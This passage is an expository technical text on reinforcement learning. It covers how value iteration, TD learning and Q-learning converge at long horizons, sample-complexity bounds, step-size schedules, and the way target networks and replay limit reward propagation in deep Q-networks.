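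Value iteration does much better if the goal is a nearly optimal policy. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, bound the number of sweeps needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum in every state. For estimates that start at zero and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is the same 66, 917 and 11,508 sweeps as in the table, this time for the policy. The bound does not depend on how close the options are in value. In a version of Feinberg and Huang's example with γ = 0.5, 18 sweeps are enough to find a policy within 0.00001 of the optimum for every M, while finding the exact optimum for M = 100 takes 145.

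The number of sweeps needed to reach a nearly optimal policy is more useful for judging how short-sighted an unfinished run is than the number needed to reach an exactly optimal one, because an agent that loses only 10^−43 of a reward by stopping early is not short-sighted in practice.

Value iteration can also need more sweeps to find the optimal policy as γ falls. In another of Feinberg and He's examples, one option gives a reward of 2 once and the other gives a reward of 1 on every move, so the repeated reward is better when γ is above 0.5. Value iteration picks the repeated reward on the third sweep when γ = 0.99, but needs 13 sweeps when γ = 0.5001 because the options are nearly tied.

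### When fewer sweeps are enough

The sweep counts in the table are worst cases, and many environments need far fewer. In the simplest such case, no reward is negative and the best policy collects every reward within D moves from any state. The D-step problem then has the same solution as the full one, so D sweeps starting from zero give the exact values. The corridor needs 101 sweeps, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. On the slippery floor, where one move in five fails, the number of moves to the end is random. With γ = 1, the entrance reaches half its true value after about 126 sweeps and 99% of it after about 140.

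A second reason is the action gap, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. If every Q estimate is less than half the gap from its true value, the best action has the largest estimate, because any two errors add up to less than the gap. If the smallest gap in any state is Δ, the contraction bound guarantees that the greedy policy is optimal once γ^k/(1 − γ) is below Δ/2. The instalment problem takes so long because its gap is less than 1 while its values are near 1/(1 − γ).

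The errors can also be much larger than the gap without doing any harm, provided they are nearly the same everywhere. For example, adding 10 to every estimate changes no decision. Errors can change a decision only through their span, which is the largest error minus the smallest. The span can shrink much faster than the errors if the environment mixes quickly, meaning that the agent's current state soon has little effect on its later states.

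If every move has a 10% chance of returning the agent to a fixed starting state, whatever action it takes, the agent will probably have returned within about ten moves. What happens after the return does not depend on the choices made before it, so later rewards raise the values of all the agent's options by about the same amount. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, but a choice matters for only about ten.

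Feinberg and He give a bound that takes this into account. For every two state-action pairs, they add up the overlap between the next-state probabilities. If c is 1 minus the smallest overlap, each sweep multiplies the span of the changes by at most γc, instead of γ. In the environment with the 10% resets, c is at most 0.9, so for γ = 0.999 and a tolerance of 0.01 the bound on the number of sweeps drops from 11,508 to 110. The values may still be hundreds below their true level when the policy is already good.

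In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, Lee (2026) combined the span and the action gap to prove that value iteration first approaches the set of tables that differ from the true Q-values by a constant, and that once it is close enough, the greedy policy is optimal from then on. The values keep converging, perhaps much more slowly. His example has three states, two actions and γ = 0.95. The true values are around 18 and the smallest action gap is 0.40. Near the end of the run, each sweep removes almost half of the error that affects decisions, but only 5% of the error common to all states. At these rates, a hundredfold reduction takes about 8 sweeps for the first error and 90 for the second.

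If value iteration starts from zero in that example, the greedy policy is optimal from the first sweep, because the better action also has the larger immediate reward in every state. But the values need about 147 sweeps to come within 0.01 of their true values.

Lee also worked out when mixing is not guaranteed to speed up convergence for every sequence of policies the algorithm might follow. This happens if even one policy has two separate groups of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters, or a group that it moves through in a fixed cycle. The instalment problem and Feinberg and Huang's example both have two separate groups, because each choice leads to a different state where the agent stays for good. The two futures never merge, so the difference between their values takes as long to add up as the values themselves.

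Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, place a condition only on the best policy, which must be unique and must always lead the agent to end up in the same group of states. They prove that the span of the error then shrinks by a constant factor per sweep, and that this factor is smaller than γ even when γ = 1. In their experiments, on a nine-state environment and a random ten-state one, the span kept falling quickly even at γ = 0.999. The proof guarantees little speed-up, though, because the guaranteed factor is γ times the n²-th root of a constant below 1, where n is the number of states. With ten states and a constant of one half, the root is 0.993.

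Fast mixing limits what we can learn about an agent's foresight from an unfinished run. If nothing the agent does now affects what happens after move ten, values that cover only ten moves may lead to the same choices as values that cover a thousand.

### Tasks without a discount

When γ = 1, the contraction factor is 1, so the contraction proof doesn't guarantee any progress. But if a task always ends within H moves, H sweeps give exact values for any discount, because the H-step problem is the whole problem. A board game with a limit of 200 moves needs at most 200 sweeps for γ = 1, while the table gives 11,508 for γ = 0.999. On such tasks, H is the better guide whenever it is smaller than the table's number. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, note that many deep reinforcement learning systems use no discounting.

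The discount does matter when the agent can revisit squares and the estimates start too high. For example, every estimate in the corridor might start at 2, although no square is worth more than 1. By the k-step interpretation, an agent that wanders for k moves and then stops receives the starting value, discounted to 2γ^k. The estimate at the entrance stays too high until this falls to the true value, γ^100, which takes 169 sweeps for γ = 0.99 and 793 for γ = 0.999. For γ = 1 it never happens, because stepping back and forth always appears to be worth 2. A table with 2 in every entry then satisfies the Bellman equation, so value iteration never changes it. Starting from zero, the same corridor needs 101 sweeps in all three cases.

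### Can a better algorithm beat one step per sweep?

Momentum speeds up convergence considerably in many optimization problems. An algorithm with momentum continues partly in the direction of its previous step, as in the acceleration methods that go back to Yurii Nesterov. Several researchers have applied momentum to value iteration, but according to Lee and Ryu, the proofs that it helps need special conditions on the transitions. One condition is reversibility, which roughly means that a recording of the agent's movements would look the same played backwards. An agent that always walks forward is as far from reversible as possible, while one that tosses a coin on every square is close to reversible. For the coin-tossing agent, plain value iteration needs thousands of sweeps to spread a reward along the 101 squares, so there is room for improvement.

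Lee and Ryu's own method, anchored value iteration, works without such conditions. After each sweep, it pulls the new table part of the way back towards the starting table:

V_k = β_k V_0 + (1 − β_k) · (one sweep applied to V_{k−1})

The weight β_k = 1/(1 + γ^−2 + γ^−4 + … + γ^−2k) shrinks with each sweep. For γ = 1 it is 1/(k + 1), and if the starting table is no higher than the result of its first sweep, the largest Bellman residual after k sweeps is at most 1/(k + 1) times the initial error. Plain value iteration has no such guarantee.

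In the corridor with γ = 1 and all estimates starting at zero, 50 sweeps of plain value iteration give a value of 1 on the 50 squares nearest the reward and 0 on the rest. The largest residual is 1, at the boundary between the two groups, and it stays 1 until the boundary reaches the entrance. After the same number of sweeps, anchored value iteration gives an estimate of 1 − d/51 at distance d, which falls evenly from 0.98 next to the reward to 0 at distance 51. No residual is then larger than 1/51, or about 0.02, but the reach has halved, because only 25 squares have an estimate above half their true value, compared with 50 under plain value iteration.

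Lee and Ryu say that their method improves the Bellman error but not the distance to the true values, for which their bound is worse than the standard one by a constant factor. A developer who judged progress by the Bellman error would think the anchored run was far ahead, although it undervalues every square between the reward and the boundary.

They also proved a lower bound for any algorithm in which each new table is the starting table plus some combination of the residuals found so far. Plain and anchored value iteration both work this way. The worst case is a one-way corridor with at least k + 2 states and a single reward. If the estimates start at zero, the first residual is nonzero only at the state next to the reward, so every table built from it is zero everywhere else. The next residual can be nonzero one state further back, and so on. After k sweeps, the estimate for the state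 at distance k + 1 is still zero, however the algorithm combines the residuals.

The true value of that square is γ^k, so the largest value error is at least γ^k times the initial one. The contraction proof shows that plain value iteration's error is at most γ^k times the initial one, so no algorithm of this kind can reduce the value error faster in the worst case. For the Bellman residual with γ = 1, the lower bound is 1/(k + 1) of the initial error, which anchoring achieves.

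*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends anchoring to agents that maximize their average reward per move. It proves the same 1/k rate and a matching lower bound for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good. Mustafin and colleagues found a constant factor per sweep in the average-reward case too. The two results are consistent because Mustafin and colleagues fix one environment and let the sweeps continue, while a worst-case bound lets the environment grow with the number of sweeps. In Lee and Ryu's 2023 proof, for example, the corridor always has more squares than the sweeps have covered. Mustafin and colleagues' constant factor gets closer to 1 as the number of states grows.

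Lee and Ryu point out that an algorithm outside their class might beat the bound, and some do. Policy iteration solves for a whole corridor in one evaluation. Updating states backward from the reward also beats the bound, as does looking several transitions ahead, though each of these longer backups takes more computation.

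## How sampling noise and step sizes slow learning at long horizons

An agent that learns from sampled transitions has to propagate reward information backward, as value iteration does, but it also has to average out the noise in its samples. In a deterministic environment there is no noise, so the agent can use α = 1. In a noisy environment it needs small step sizes, which also slow propagation because the distance reward information travels grows with the sum of the step sizes.

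### One state with a random ending

A single state is enough to compare the two effects. Each move gives a reward of 1, after which the agent stays in the state with probability p, and otherwise the walk ends. Theorists build hard test problems out of such states, often with p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). For γ = 0.99, the walk ends on one move in 297 on average, and the true value is 1/(1 − γp) = 75.

An agent that knew p could make full backups. Each one multiplies the error by γp, about 0.987, so an estimate that starts at zero comes within 1 of the true value after 322 backups.

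An agent that doesn't know p gets a target of about 75 after most moves and 1 after an ending, so the target has a standard deviation of 4.3. Each update adds a little of this noise to the estimate and removes very little of the old noise, because the target contains the state's own estimate. The estimate therefore keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 26√α, or about 8 when α = 0.1. Reducing this to 1 requires α ≈ 0.0014, but then the estimate takes about 36,000 updates to reach half its true value, compared with 520 when α = 0.1. With the smaller α, the average estimate comes within 1 of the true value after about 225,000 updates.

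If a simulator supplies many sampled next states at once, the agent can instead keep α = 1 and average about 700 targets in each backup. It then needs only 322 backups in a row, but they use 225,000 transitions in total. Monte Carlo learning doesn't have to carry reward information backward one step at a time, but the return from a single walk has a standard deviation of 28, so the agent needs about 800 walks of 297 moves each, or 237,000 transitions.

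The best method does only about twice as well as one-step learning. It counts how often the walk ends, estimates p from that count and puts the estimate into the formula for the value. This takes about 104,000 transitions to reach a standard deviation of 1. Most of the data requirement therefore comes from the environment, not from one-step learning. Endings are rare, and the agent has to see about 350 of them to estimate their frequency precisely enough.

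### Why the cost grows with the cube of the horizon

In the same example, the variance of a single target is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Each update removes only a fraction of about α(1 − γ) of the old error, so noise builds up until the variance of the estimate is proportional to α/(1 − γ)². Keeping the error below a tolerance ε therefore requires a step size proportional to ε²(1 − γ)². The starting error then takes about 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates to fade, which is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

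Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that this holds in general. They assume a simulator that draws one next state for every entry of the table in each iteration, so the agent updates all entries at once. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The sample complexity is the number of transitions the agent needs to bring the error of every entry below ε, where ε is at most 1. For TD learning it is about

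|S| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where |S| is the number of states. (This formula and the ones below leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratios are meaningful.) Earlier analyses of plain TD learning had given the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). The third power is the best possible, because Pananjady and Wainwright had proved in 2020 that no algorithm can need fewer transitions on every problem. Theorists call such an algorithm minimax optimal.

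Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 multiplies the number of transitions needed by about 1,000. In the example, the statistician would need about 105 million instead of 104,000. An agent that knew p would need only about 15 times as many full backups to come within 1 of the true value, about 4,960 instead of 322.

The cubic dependence on the horizon also holds for tasks that always end within H moves. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimax rate of |S||A|H³/ε² for finding a good policy in such tasks, where |A| is the number of actions. It attributes the three factors of H to the greater variance of longer returns, the variance that accumulates from step to step, and the need for accurate estimates at every step simultaneously.

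### What taking a maximum costs

Q-learning has to find the best policy as well as evaluate it, and the best possible sample complexity for that problem is |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²). Li and colleagues proved that Q-learning needs about

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

if there are at least two actions. They also constructed a problem with only four states and two actions in which it cannot do better. Here the step from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 multiplies the cost by 10,000.

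The extra factor comes from overestimation. The critical state in their problem is like the one above, except that the agent has two identical actions, each with its own estimate. Q-learning puts the larger estimate into the target, and the larger of two noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each is unbiased.

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.0014, the step size that was small enough for TD learning, the larger estimate exceeds the average of the two by only about 0.065. But the state leads back to itself, so this excess enters every later target and accumulates to 75 times its size, which makes the estimate about 5 too high. Reducing the bias to 1 requires a step size 24 times smaller and therefore about 24 times as many updates. With γ = 0.999 the ratio is about 240. In general the bias is proportional to √α/(1 − γ)^1.5, so the step size has to be proportional to (1 − γ)³ε². This is the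 constant step size in Li and colleagues' theorem, and it gives the fourth power.

Large steps make the bias much worse. With α = 0.1, an ending lowers the estimate of one action for only a few updates, and the other action has usually not led to an ending in that time. The maximum therefore hides almost every ending, and the estimate settles close to 100, the value of a walk that never ends. Overestimation makes distant rewards look larger than they are, which is the opposite of short-sightedness. It does no harm to the agent's choices in this state because the two actions are equally good. It changes decisions when it differs between options, for example by making the agent prefer a noisy option to a slightly better, predictable one.

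Other methods avoid the extra factor. According to Li and colleagues, an agent can reach the third power by estimating the transition probabilities from its samples and then planning with them, or by using variance-reduced Q-learning, which periodically computes an accurate reference table from many samples and then learns only the corrections to it. Double Q-learning, a better-known remedy for overestimation, keeps two tables and uses one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. Li and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs fewer samples than plain Q-learning.

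More recent work has not changed the result for plain Q-learning. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as worse than the best possible by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) analyses Q-learning with a batch of samples per update, which allows a step size that does not shrink with ε. Its guarantee contains the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), and it is an open question whether a better proof could lower this to the fourth.

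### Choosing how fast the steps shrink

A constant step size always leaves some noise in the estimates, so most convergence proofs use step sizes that shrink over time. How fast they shrink determines how much a long horizon slows learning. The looping square, which gives a reward of 1 on every move and never ends, has no randomness, so it shows only the time needed to carry reward information backward. Its estimate reaches half the true value when the step sizes add up to about 0.69/(1 − γ), which is 69 for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. The table gives the number of updates this takes.

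| Step size on the j-th update | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)j) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 1/j^0.6 | 4,300 | 1.3 million |
| 1/j^0.8 | 700,000 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 1/j | 10^30 | 10^301 |

The sum of the steps 1/j grows logarithmically, so the number of updates grows exponentially with the effective horizon. Even-Dar and Mansour's guarantee for this linear schedule contains the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10^30 for γ = 0.99 and 10^301 for γ = 0.999, as in the table.

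For the polynomial schedule 1/j^ω, the sum grows like j^(1−ω), and the number of updates grows with the power 1/(1 − ω) of the horizon. That is the 2.5th power for ω = 0.6 and the fifth for ω = 0.8. Even-Dar and Mansour's bound on the number of iterations is the sum of two terms:

(1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω))

The term on the right is the time needed to carry reward information backward, as given in the table, and the term on the left is the time needed to average out sampling noise. Step sizes that shrink faster average out noise better but carry reward information more slowly. With ω = 0.6 the averaging term contains roughly the 6.7th power of the horizon, while with ω = 0.8 both terms contain the fifth power. For long horizons ω = 0.8 is the best compromise, but the learning time then also grows with 1/ε^2.5 instead of 1/ε².

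The schedule in the second row of the table avoids the compromise. Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, analysed this rescaled linear schedule, whose steps stay close to 1 for the first few updates and shrink to one half after 1/(1 − γ) updates. In the looping square, the error after k updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) of its initial value. Wainwright proved a bound for Q-learning that scales with the fifth power of the horizon and with 1/ε². Li and colleagues later lowered the power to four for the same schedule, up to logarithmic factors in the step size.

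With the rescaled schedule, reward information in the corridor travels quickly for about one effective horizon and then slows down. The sum of the first k step sizes is about ln(1 + (1 − γ)k)/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the reach is 100 squares after about 170 passes, 200 after about 640 and 459 after nearly 10,000. At 459 squares, discounting leaves the reward with less than 1% of its weight, so the slowdown does little harm if the goal is to maximize discounted reward.

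The step-size schedule has to fit the problem. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys convergence rates for updates of this kind. With steps of c/(k + h), where c and h are constants, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/k if c is above a threshold, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow if c is below it. The plain 1/j schedule has c = 1, which is far below the threshold at long horizons. Steps that shrink like 1/k^z, with z between 0 and 1, give a slower rate of 1/k^z, but that rate does not depend on c. An engineer who cannot work out the threshold may reasonably prefer these steps.

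### Learning from a single stream of experience

An agent without a simulator updates only the state it is in and the action it takes, so it has to wait for rare situations to occur. Li and colleagues extended their result to this case. They assume a fixed policy for collecting the data, under which the agent eventually visits every state-action pair. Let μ_min be the share of time that the agent spends on the least visited pair, and let t_mix be the mixing time, the number of moves after which its position hardly depends on where it started. Q-learning then needs about

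1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ))

transitions. The term on the left is the earlier result with 1/μ_min in place of |S||A|. The term on the right is a warm-up cost that hardly depends on the required accuracy.

If the agent spent equal time on every pair, 1/μ_min would equal |S||A|, but it is often much larger. Suppose an agent in the corridor chooses its direction by coin toss and starts again at the entrance after each walk. The corridor has 202 state-action pairs, but a walk takes 10,302 moves on average, and the agent steps forward from the last square once per walk. So 1/μ_min is 10,302, about 51 times |S||A|. The agent visits this last square, next to the reward, less than any other, yet the estimates for all other squares depend on the estimates there.

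The step size also has to depend on μ_min. In Li and colleagues' theorem, the constant step for a run of T transitions is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)Tμ_min), and the agent usually doesn't know μ_min in advance. Shrinking each entry's step size with its own visit count avoids part of this problem, because the step size stays large for rarely visited entries.

Chen and Maguluri give a bound for a similar setting, where each transition is drawn independently from the long-run frequencies of the data-collecting policy. With a constant step size α, the starting error shrinks by a fraction of about μ_min(1 − γ)α/2 per update. Their sample complexity is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁵μ_min³ε²). For the coin-tossing agent, the factor 1/μ_min³ is about 10^12, while the corresponding factor in Li and colleagues' bound is about 10^4. Chen and Maguluri explain that their result is not tight because their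 method covers many algorithms and does not use the special properties of Q-learning.

### Typical problems

Two valid guarantees for nearly the same algorithm differ by eight orders of magnitude, so a bound alone cannot predict how long a training run will take. Between 2019 and 2021, the guarantee for Q-learning with the rescaled schedule improved from the fifth power of the effective horizon to the fourth because of better proofs, with no change to the algorithm. The lower bounds are firmer, but they show only that at least one problem is that hard.

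Wainwright's bounds replace part of the dependence on the horizon with two properties of the problem. One is the span of the optimal Q-values, the largest minus the smallest. The other is σ, the largest standard deviation of a single target computed from the true Q-values. For the rescaled schedule and estimates that start at zero, the number of iterations is at most about

(max|Q*|/(1 − γ) + span/(1 − γ)²)/ε + σ²/((1 − γ)³ε²)

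For small ε, the term with σ² dominates. In the worst case, σ is 1/(1 − γ), so this term grows as the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). In the state with the random ending, σ² is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the term grows as the fourth power.

In an environment where every move has a 10% chance of returning the agent to a fixed starting state, the span is at most about 10 for any γ, so σ is at most 5. The power of the horizon in the bound then drops to three. For γ = 0.999 and ε = 1, the bound is about 40,000 times smaller than the worst case. In a deterministic environment, σ is zero, so the last term of the bound is also zero.

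To test the theory, Wainwright simulated Q-learning on a five-state problem built around states with random endings, using 1,000 runs of a million steps each. The number of iterations needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew as the effective horizon to the power 4.03 for the rescaled schedule and 4.07 for 1/j^0.75, close to the predicted power of four. The simulations used γ between 0.60 and 0.90, so the effective horizon was at most 10 steps. The evidence for longer horizons is Li and colleagues' proof.

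Wainwright also gave an example in which the bound is far too loose. From a starting state, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, where it stays forever. It receives 1 on every move in one state and −1 on every move in the other. The two values are 1/(1 − γ) and −1/(1 − γ), so σ is as large as it can be and the bound grows with the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). Wainwright notes that this growth does not occur in practice. The noise enters only at the starting state, which the agent never returns to, so it doesn't build up through that state's own estimate. A direct calculation for the rescaled schedule gives the third power instead.

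The theorems fix the error tolerance ε at 1 or less, while values can grow to 1/(1 − γ). An error of 1 is therefore about 1% of the largest possible value for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999. If the error only needs to stay within a fixed percentage of that largest value, the statistician's count in the random-ending example grows in proportion to the effective horizon instead of its cube.

The reach requires even less accuracy, because it counts a value as learned once it is half the true value. With α = 0.1, TD learning reaches that point in the random-ending state after about 520 updates for γ = 0.99 and 5,200 for γ = 0.999. The remaining noise is about 11% of the value in both cases. In this example, noise therefore adds little to the number of updates needed to extend the reach, even though it accounts for most of the updates needed to learn accurate values.

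An agent can need more accurate value estimates to choose good actions than it needs for reward information to reach distant states. Delaying a reward by one move reduces its value by only a fraction 1 − γ, so the options the agent has to tell apart become closer in value as γ approaches 1. If those options lead to separate futures with independent noise, telling them apart can take nearly the full number of transitions given in the theorems.

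## Target networks and replay in deep Q-learning

An agent that plays a video game from the screen rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless to it. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an estimated Q value for each action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) published the standard version, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* and trained it on Atari games.

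Plain Q-learning works badly with a network for two reasons. Successive transitions resemble each other, so the network fits whatever the agent is doing now and forgets the rest. Each weight change also affects the estimates for many states at once, including the next state, whose estimate is part of the target. DQN deals with the first problem by storing transitions and with the second by freezing a copy of the network:

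1. The agent acts, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It puts each transition (s, a, r, s′) into a replay buffer, which drops the oldest transitions once it is full.
2. Every few moves, the program draws a random minibatch from the buffer, for example 32 transitions.
3. For each of them it computes the target r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′), where Q⁻ is the frozen copy, called the target network.
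4. It changes the weights of the other network, the online network, by a small step that reduces the squared gap between estimate and target.
5. After C such updates, it copies the online network's weights into the target network.

The replay buffer contains transitions from older policies. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not harm the original DQN, because Q-learning can learn from another policy's transitions.

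### At most one backup per copy

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at zero. Until the first copy, the frozen network gives every square a value of zero, so only the last square has a nonzero target. Even if the online network learns that target perfectly, further updates add nothing because all the other targets are still zero. After the first copy, the square at d = 2 also has a nonzero target, and after the second copy, so does the square at d = 3.

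Between copies, then, the network can absorb at most one further backup. If it fits its targets perfectly every time, DQN is value iteration with one sweep per copy. If it doesn't, it is slower. (A network may also give some value to squares that no backup has reached, because they look like squares near the reward. That is a guess, and until the backups arrive no target will correct it.)

### Speeds in a long corridor

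How far the network moves toward its backed-up targets between copies to the target network depends on how often it replays each transition. The calculation here uses a corridor of 1,000 squares, a buffer that holds one forward transition from each square (N = 1,000), and a table in place of the network. Each update draws one transition at random and uses a step size of α.

Without a target network, each update has a 1/N chance of drawing a given square, and if it does, it moves that square's estimate a fraction α of the way to its target. On average, the equation for repeated walks therefore holds with α/N in place of α, and the reach moves by α/N squares per update. With α = 0.1 and N = 1,000, that is one square every 10,000 updates.

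With a frozen copy, the target for a square stays at the copy's value during all C updates. Each update leaves on average a fraction 1 − α/N of the gap between the estimate and this target, so C updates leave (1 − α/N)^C of it. From one copy to the next, the equation for f(d), the fraction of its true value that a square has attained, becomes

f_new(d) = (1 − p) f_old(d) + p f_old(d − 1), with p = 1 − (1 − α/N)^C

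In the coin game, the marker now gets one toss per copy of the target network, with probability p of heads, so reward information travels back an average of p states per copy. Since p can't exceed 1, the average can't exceed the limit of one backup per copy.

| Updates between copies, C | States per copy, p | States in the same number of updates without a target network | Updates until d = 100 has half its value |
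|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 1.05 million |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6 million |
| 100,000 | nearly 1 | 10 | 10 million |

Without a target network, the last column would be 1 million. Copying adds almost no delay while C is well below N/α, which is 10,000 updates here. When C is far above N/α, nearly all the updates refine a backup that the network has already learned. Minibatches of B transitions speed up replay by a factor of B, so the number to compare with C becomes N/(αB).

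*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives a matching result for the largest error. When every table entry is updated at once, the worst-case factor by which the error shrinks per copy is γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^C, which equals 1 − p(1 − γ) with p = 1 − (1 − α)^C. This factor falls as C grows, from that of ordinary Q-learning at C = 1 toward γ, the factor for value iteration. Per update, however, the error shrinks more slowly as C grows. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it shrinks by 0.1% per update when C = 1, by 0.065% when C = 10 and by 0.01% when C = 100. In a table without noise, freezing the targets can only slow learning down.

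### Soft updates

Many newer agents do not copy all at once. After each update they move every weight of the target network a small fraction τ towards the online network, an idea that became popular with methods for controlling robots:

Q⁻ ← (1 − τ)Q⁻ + τQ

The best case is an online network that fits its targets perfectly after every update. In the corridor, the online estimate at d is then always γ times the target network's estimate at d − 1, and the fractions in the target network follow

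f⁻_{k+1}(d) = (1 − τ) f⁻_k(d) + τ f⁻_k(d − 1)

This is the same equation with τ as the probability of heads, so the reward moves back by at most about τ states per update. With τ = 0.005, that is at most one state every 200 updates, the same as for a full copy every 200 updates. In Lee's proof for slow soft updates, each update likewise moves the target network by a fraction τ of one full backup, apart from corrections of order τ².

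If the online network also learns slowly, the two delays add up. Reward information from distance d − 1 takes on average N/α updates to reach the online estimate at distance d, and then another 1/τ to reach the target network. In the corridor with 1,000 squares and τ = 0.005, that is 10,000 + 200 updates per square, so replay causes almost all of the delay.

### Ceilings in actual training runs

Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on the number of copies in a run. Calculating that number requires knowing the unit of the copy period, which papers give in updates, agent decisions or video frames.

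Mnih and colleagues copied the network every 10,000 updates and made one update every four decisions. They trained their agent for 50 million frames, which they equate with about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 38 days is about 200 million frames, so the 50 million are decisions lasting four frames each. That gives 12.5 million updates and 1,250 copies. If the period were 10,000 decisions instead of 10,000 updates, there would be four times as many copies. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined DQN with six later improvements and copied the network every 32,000 frames, or 2,000 updates, during runs of 200 million frames. It also used 3-step returns, so each backup covered three steps.

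Soft actor-critic is a standard method for simulated robots, in which a separate policy network chooses the actions. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used τ = 0.005 and one update per step. The more recent agent in the table is MR.Q, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025). MR.Q copies its weights to the target network every 250 updates, makes one update per step and uses 3-step returns. The table assumes a run of a million steps for both agents.

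| Run | γ | Effective horizon | Target network | Steps per backup | Ceiling for the whole run | Share of the run needed to cover the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.99 | 100 | copy every 10,000 updates | 1 | 1,250 steps | 8% |
| Rainbow | 0.99 | 100 | copy every 2,000 updates | 3 | 18,750 steps | 0.5% |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.99 | 100 | τ = 0.005 | 1 | 5,000 steps | 2% |
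| MR.Q | 0.99 | 100 | copy every 250 updates | 3 | 12,000 steps | 0.8% |

All four ceilings are far above the effective horizon, so in full-length runs with γ = 0.99, the target network doesn't stop reward information from traveling as far back as the discount allows.

The ceiling falls below the effective horizon when a run has fewer than C/(n(1 − γ)) updates, where n is the number of steps per backup. This can happen when the discount is close to 1 or the run is short. With γ = 0.999, DQN would need 80% of its run to cover the horizon of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.9999, the ceilings of DQN and soft actor-critic would be below the horizon of 10,000 steps, and those of Rainbow and MR.Q slightly above it. As for short runs, researchers often test agents on 100,000 decisions of Atari play, about two hours. With its original settings, DQN would copy its target network only twice, so reward information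 could travel back at most about three steps. Rainbow would make 12 copies, for a ceiling of about 40 steps.

Reward information may not travel back as far as the upper limit allows. DQN's buffer holds a million transitions, and the program draws from it 320,000 times between copies, so nearly three quarters of the buffer goes unused in each period. If every stored transition had its own table entry and α were 0.1, p would be about 0.03, and the 1,250 copies would move the reward back by about 39 steps, less than the effective horizon. A network does better only if an update for one screen also improves the estimates for similar screens. How far reward information travels in an actual DQN run therefore depends on how well the network generalizes, which cannot be determined from C or γ.

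### A small test on a mountain road

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's experiments allow a rough check at a smaller scale. They used mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The reward is −1 per step, γ is 1, and they copied the network's weights to the target network every 1,000 steps. A good agent reaches the top in about 125 steps.

Over the first 50 episodes, one-step Q-learning averaged 1,155 steps per episode across 100 independent runs. That is about 58,000 steps and 57 copies, so by the end of this period its targets could count only about 57 steps of cost, less than half of a good trip. With 20-step returns, the average over the same episodes, also across 100 runs, was 305 steps. That allowed only 15 copies, but they could carry information across 300 steps. Over the last 50 of the 500 episodes, the averages were 441 steps for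 one-step Q-learning and 128 with 20-step returns. These results fit the ceiling, but they aren't a clean test of it because longer returns also change learning in other ways.

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tested six methods, all with 20-step backups, and changed only the copy period for each, comparing copies every 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. All six did worse with 2,000 than with 500. Q-learning's average episode lengthened only from 152 to 161 steps, but Tree Backup's lengthened from 194 to 339. Tree Backup uses the target network's estimates for the actions not taken at every step of the backup, while 20-step Q-learning uses the target network only at the end. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton suggest that methods that take more estimates from the target network are hurt more when it is out of date. In terms of the corridor example, Tree Backup's backups are shorter than 20 steps on average,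 so each copy carries the reward less far.

### Why freeze the targets at all

Freezing the targets is worthwhile despite its drawbacks because Q-learning can diverge with a network, unlike with a table. Lee studied the simplest case in which this happens, linear Q-learning, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action. At one extreme, ordinary Q-learning copies the weights to the target after every update. At the other, the algorithm fits the weights completely to the frozen targets before each copy, which amounts to value iteration with a refit after every sweep. If both converge, they reach the same solution, but either can converge when the other does not.

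For example, suppose there is a single weight, and a full backup and refit turn an error of 1 into −0.9. Repeating this slowly shrinks the error. But if the step size is so large that each update goes one and a half times the distance to the refitted weight, a single update turns an error of 1 into −1.85, and ordinary Q-learning diverges. If the targets stay frozen, the weight overshoots less with each update and settles at the refitted value, so Q-learning with long copy periods converges.

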